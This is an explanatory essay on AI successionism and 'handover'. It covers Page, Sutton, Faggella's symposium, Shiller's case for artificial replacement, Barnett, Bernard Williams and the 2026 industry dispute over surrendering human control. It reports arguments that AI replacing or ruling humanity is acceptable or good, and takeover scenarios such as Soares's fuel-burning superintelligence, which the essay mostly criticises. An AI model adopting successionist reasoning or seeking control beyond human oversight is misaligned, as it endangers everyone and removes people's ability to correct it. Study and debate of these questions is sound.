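Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writes that the view that AI should replace humanity has gained ground among technologists over the past decade. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes a New York Times account of a 2015 argument on the subject between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him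 a "specieist".

The word "speciesist", as it is usually spelled, comes from arguments about animals. Critics such as Peter Singer use "speciesism" to mean giving a creature less consideration merely because of its species, and compare it to racism. Page extended the charge to people who prefer humans to digital minds.

Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, asked people to imagine that AIs take over and kill us all, and asked, "is it so bad?" He said that we succeeded earlier forms of life, so it is "kind of arrogant" to expect ours to last for ever. The astronomer and philosopher Milan Ćirković likewise thinks that much of the alarm about AI comes from excessive attachment to our own species and time. He accepts that the transition may be dangerous, but thinks we should encourage humanity's move into a postbiological age.

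In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor". Samuel attended, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences far better than ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Afterwards a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI that had learned from human writing.

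Samuel says this is not a fringe view. The symposium shows that some people in important jobs hold it, but not how many, because people who accept an invitation to such an event are hardly typical. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that successionism doesn't seem popular or common in San Francisco, although she has overheard people defend it.

### Inevitable, acceptable or good

People who welcome AI as our successor may be claiming that it will replace us whatever we do, that this would be acceptable, or that this would make the world better.

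Page's remark that the best intelligence would win sounds like both a prediction and an endorsement. But winning a competition for resources only shows that the winner is best at getting resources. Rats that reach a remote island may wipe out its birds without being better than them. Even if our replacement were certain, that wouldn't make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make killing good.

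Sutton is right that species have always replaced one another, but that is a poor guide to what we should accept. If our ancestors had deliberately exterminated the Neanderthals, most of us would call it an atrocity, even if we owed our existence partly to it. The researcher's right to accept his own death doesn't extend to accepting death on behalf of eight billion other people.

Faggella's claim that replacement could be good is the most ambitious, and it needs an argument about what makes one future better than another.

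### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy.

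His moral argument starts from most people's belief that we shouldn't enrich ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations. It is harder than it looks to explain why we shouldn't. If we burn coal for another century, people will meet different partners and have different children than they otherwise would. The people who later suffer in a hotter world will exist only because of our choice, so we won't have made any of them worse off than they would have been.

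Most of us still think the choice would be wrong. Shiller infers that it must be wrong because it favours a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we also have a reason to choose a much better future whenever that would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different individuals would live in it. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

Suppose the land and energy that support one human life with a well-being of 10 could instead support five artificial lives with a well-being of 20 each (these figures are invented). If we use those resources for the human, we give up 90 units of well-being in every generation. Shiller concludes that once we can create such beings, the "good and decent thing" would be to bring about our own extinction and let them have the resources.

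He rules out killing or forcing anyone. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't say we would have a duty to do this, and he accepts that people may have a right to natural children. Some people would surely use that right, so his proposal might never lead to complete extinction.

One could object that we should improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that designing a new creature is probably easier than improving an existing one, and that improved humans would still need a lot of farmland. One could also object that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that we could keep a few small human communities if diversity required them.

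The argument is careful, but it seems to prove too much, because Shiller's artificial creatures would also have to make way as soon as someone could design better ones, and so would their successors. It is also doubtful that the harm to us would be small. Many people care a great deal about whether humanity continues, and they would lose something important even if they lived out their lives in comfort. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias towards one's own group.

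His argument, the best one for replacement, also doesn't support an AI taking over against our will. It applies only if we can choose what our successors are like, which MIRI says nobody knows how to do. That problem is what makes AI dangerous, and if we solved it, we could build AI that was kind to its successors and to us.

### Why AI differs from an asteroid

Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, makes an argument that also applies to an AI takeover nobody chose. He addresses effective altruists who want to delay AI to make it safer. He says they usually argue that delay would reduce the risk of extinction, and that even a slight reduction is worth years of lost progress because extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future.

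Barnett thinks this reasoning suits an asteroid much better than AI. A large enough asteroid would end civilisation, but an AI that killed or disempowered us could build a civilisation across many galaxies. Anyone who gives equal weight to the well-being of all conscious beings needs a further reason to think most of the future's value would be lost. He suspects the real reason is usually a preference for the human species as such. He compares our replacement by AI to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.

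Barnett is right that the argument needs another premise. Bostrom's calculation of 10⁵⁸ future lives includes people who live as software, so a future with an enormous number of lives need not be biological. The comparison with generations is weaker, because parents usually want their children to exist and children don't usually kill their parents to take their property.

He agrees that it would be terrible for everyone now alive to die. But he thinks faster AI progress may be in their interests, because advanced AI could cure ageing and many diseases, and people will die while they wait for it. He thinks faster progress is the more sensible choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%.

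However, the case for delay depends less on the total risk than on how much of it a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that means removing about a thirteenth of it. Nobody knows whether a year of research would achieve that. But the calculation gives no special weight to the human species, so people can favour delay without the speciesism that Barnett suspects.

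### What kind of heir would AI be?

Barnett accepts that one could also argue for delay on the grounds that AI would create less value than humans, but he says people seldom make this case properly. Yudkowsky and Soares try to make it. They say they care about all minds, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and hope humanity will one day build minds greater than its own. But they think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be a terrible successor even by these generous standards.

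One of their reasons is that AI may not be conscious. A machine might plan, talk and build starships without experiencing anything, in which case nobody would enjoy the future it created. Faggella should share this worry, since he holds that the flame matters more than the torch.

Shiller admits he can't show that artificial minds would have experiences. He calls it "very reasonable" to think we could never know, but says that such doubts don't affect the moral question and that a better understanding of minds might remove them. He is right that people who object to replacement only because they think machines can't be conscious may have to change their minds. But while the doubt remains, it is a strong reason to wait, because we couldn't undo the replacement if our successors turned out to feel nothing.

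Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason is that even a conscious superintelligence might not want a universe full of flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable from 2023. A superintelligence burns all life on Earth and aliens around other stars for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it had itself taken apart long ago because that was the most efficient way to put on more shows.

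The parable is a good answer to people who value intelligence or complexity for its own sake. One of them may be Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement and describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. The parable also helps explain why respect for other kinds of mind doesn't require us to give power to all of them. An AI that didn't share this respect could stop any other civilisation from arising within its reach.

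Barnett replies to such arguments that nobody has good evidence about which goals advanced AI will have. An AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours, so he thinks we should suspend judgement. He has a point, since the puppet shows are as speculative as Faggella's bliss, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up some of our concern for others.

We know more about a human future than about one in which AI has replaced us. Most people want themselves and their children to be happy, so a human future would contain many people trying to make conscious lives go well, even if they did it badly. We don't know whether an AI future would contain anyone trying to do that. If we should suspend judgement about whether the replacement would be a loss, that is a reason to delay it, because it would be irreversible.

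Even if the successors were conscious, kind and happier than us, it would still be wrong to kill people to make room for them, just as a hospital may not kill a patient because somebody else would get more out of life. Yudkowsky and Soares call killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision "supervillain behavior". Barnett and Shiller don't defend such killing either, so their arguments give little support to Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all.

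This objection doesn't apply to a peaceful replacement that everyone accepted. On the equivalence view, there might be nothing wrong with such a replacement. Anyone who still objects has to say what would be lost if happier beings took our place.

### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that we are entitled to care about humanity because it is ours. He was writing about animals and imaginary aliens, but his argument also applies to AI.

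Williams thinks that people who feel insignificant when they look at the stars and people who condemn speciesism often make the same mistake. They imagine a point of view outside all creatures from which one could rank their importance. Christians believed that God had such a view. Without one, there is no standard for measuring our importance to the universe, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, though we can still be important to ourselves.

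When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help because they are human, without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams says this reflects that humans matter more to us, which need not mean that they matter more in some absolute sense.

Singer would base our decisions on traits such as self-awareness instead of species. Williams asks why those traits should count if being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we value human beings too. Another is that a universe containing such traits is simply better, but that brings back the cosmic ranking.

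Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary being who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks that if we felt all of it, even for a few seconds, we would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. He thinks we can and should extend our sympathies to other creatures, but that we can do so only as humans with a particular place in the world.

Williams ends by imagining benevolent, fair and far-sighted aliens who have studied our history and concluded that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who believe that morality consists of principles any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

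If he is right, Sutton's charge of arrogance applies only to people who think the universe needs humans, not to those who just want humanity to go on. Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

But a racist could likewise admit that white people have no special importance to the universe and add that he is on their side. Barnett similarly suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound convincing.

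Williams gives two reasons why favouring humans differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely stopped at "he's black". They made false claims about intelligence or character that helped to keep racists in power. We don't need false claims about other animals to explain why we rescue people first. The second reason is that people of another race can reply to us, whereas the only question about animals is how we should treat them.

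Neither reason is enough. A racist who gave up the false claims and appealed only to loyalty to his own race would still be wrong to deny other people jobs or votes. An AI could also dispute our reasons. Williams saw that intelligent aliens would raise a new kind of question, and that anyone who asked only how we should treat them would seriously underestimate the problem. He also conceded that group loyalty often comes with lies, coercion and violence.

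Loyalty to our species can still be defended in a more limited form. Racism is wrong largely because of what it does to its victims, and loyalty to a group doesn't excuse harming outsiders. But the people of a small nation can refuse to be absorbed by a richer and better-governed neighbour without thinking themselves superior or harming the neighbour. Similarly, humanity can refuse to die out for the sake of beings who don't yet exist. If conscious AIs did exist, they would have claims of their own, and loyalty to our species wouldn't entitle us to enslave or torture them.

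Utilitarians can reply that they don't need a cosmic point of view, because a person can care about everyone equally. Williams could answer that this is one human attitude among others, and that people who lack it aren't making a mistake. Philosophers still disagree about whether moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone cares about, so this part of the argument remains open. But successionists can't show that the rest of us are prejudiced just by pointing out that we prefer our own kind.

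### Replacement by transformed humans

Émile Torres (2026) thinks the current attention to successionists misses most of the people whose plans would replace humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* distinguishes people who want separate AI systems to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, for example by merging with machines or moving their minds into computers. Many in the second group reject AI successionism, but Torres argues that their plans would still end with the disappearance of ordinary humans.

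Torres grants that one can want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to live on beside them, but finds this "coexistence view" implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and we would be taking up resources they wanted. Torres cites Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of people who look forward to a posthuman future. Altman has said that we must merge with machines to survive, and Amodei has written that digital minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits.

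The distinction is useful, and Samuel also met people at the symposium who wanted to transform humanity instead of handing the world to separate machines. But Torres goes too far in treating support for radical enhancement as support for extinction. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. A person can want longer lives and digital minds without wanting everyone else to disappear, even if Torres is right that pursuing them would lead to extinction. That outcome isn't certain either, because posthumans who had once been human might care enough about ordinary people to leave them some resources.

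These positions are easy to confuse with one another and with handover, in which humans are still alive but have deliberately given AI final decision-making power.

| View | Who would run the future | What would happen to ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI successionism | Separate AI systems | They might die out |
| Posthuman replacement | Transformed humans | They would die out |
| Coexistence | Transformed humans | They would live on beside them |
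| Handover | AI | They would live on without the final say |

### The dispute over handover

By late 2026 the industry was arguing much more about handing society over to machines than about machines replacing humans. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to run society. He said that people shared it because they thought this outcome inevitable, without agreeing that it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his listeners to reject the consensus, and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own.

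Teslo met the same resignation in San Francisco. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He thought such rule much better than everyone dying.

Others think a handover could be good. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as saying that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and ours. She doubts anyone could establish that it was aligned, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

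The dispute became public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted a company slide from several years earlier describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In February, Amodei had said that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had publicly opposed giving up human control.

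Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He argued that people shouldn't give up self-determination or legitimate government for efficiency or security, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

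Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his previous remarks on the subject. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, and doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. The remarks Mills quoted fit Mowshowitz's reading better, because they are mostly about particular kinds of decision and leave room for people to stay in charge of other kinds.

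Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that companies reject handover without having a better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government doesn't solve this problem, because if AI does most of the research, policing and administration, people may gradually lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over.

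Supporters of handover often compare it to self-driving cars. They say it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. But we can count road accidents, and we agree that fewer are better. We have no such record for governing a world, and people disagree about what good government is. A city can also ban self-driving cars if they turn out to be dangerous, while people might have no way to remove an AI that controlled the army and the courts.

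Another of Williams's stories closely resembles a handover. Benevolent aliens, much better than we are at running peaceful societies, painlessly rid us of whatever customs and prejudices they find destabilising. Williams thought that people would divide into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters could appeal to loyalty to humanity without denying the aliens' good intentions. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, takes the resisters' side against AI, writing that "there is no view from nowhere about humanity". He argues that people want different things, so any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

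Someone might support handing government over to AI because they value human lives and think people govern badly. But if the handover were permanent, people's survival would depend on the AI's goals. If people had misjudged those goals, the AI could replace humanity, and nobody would be able to stop it.
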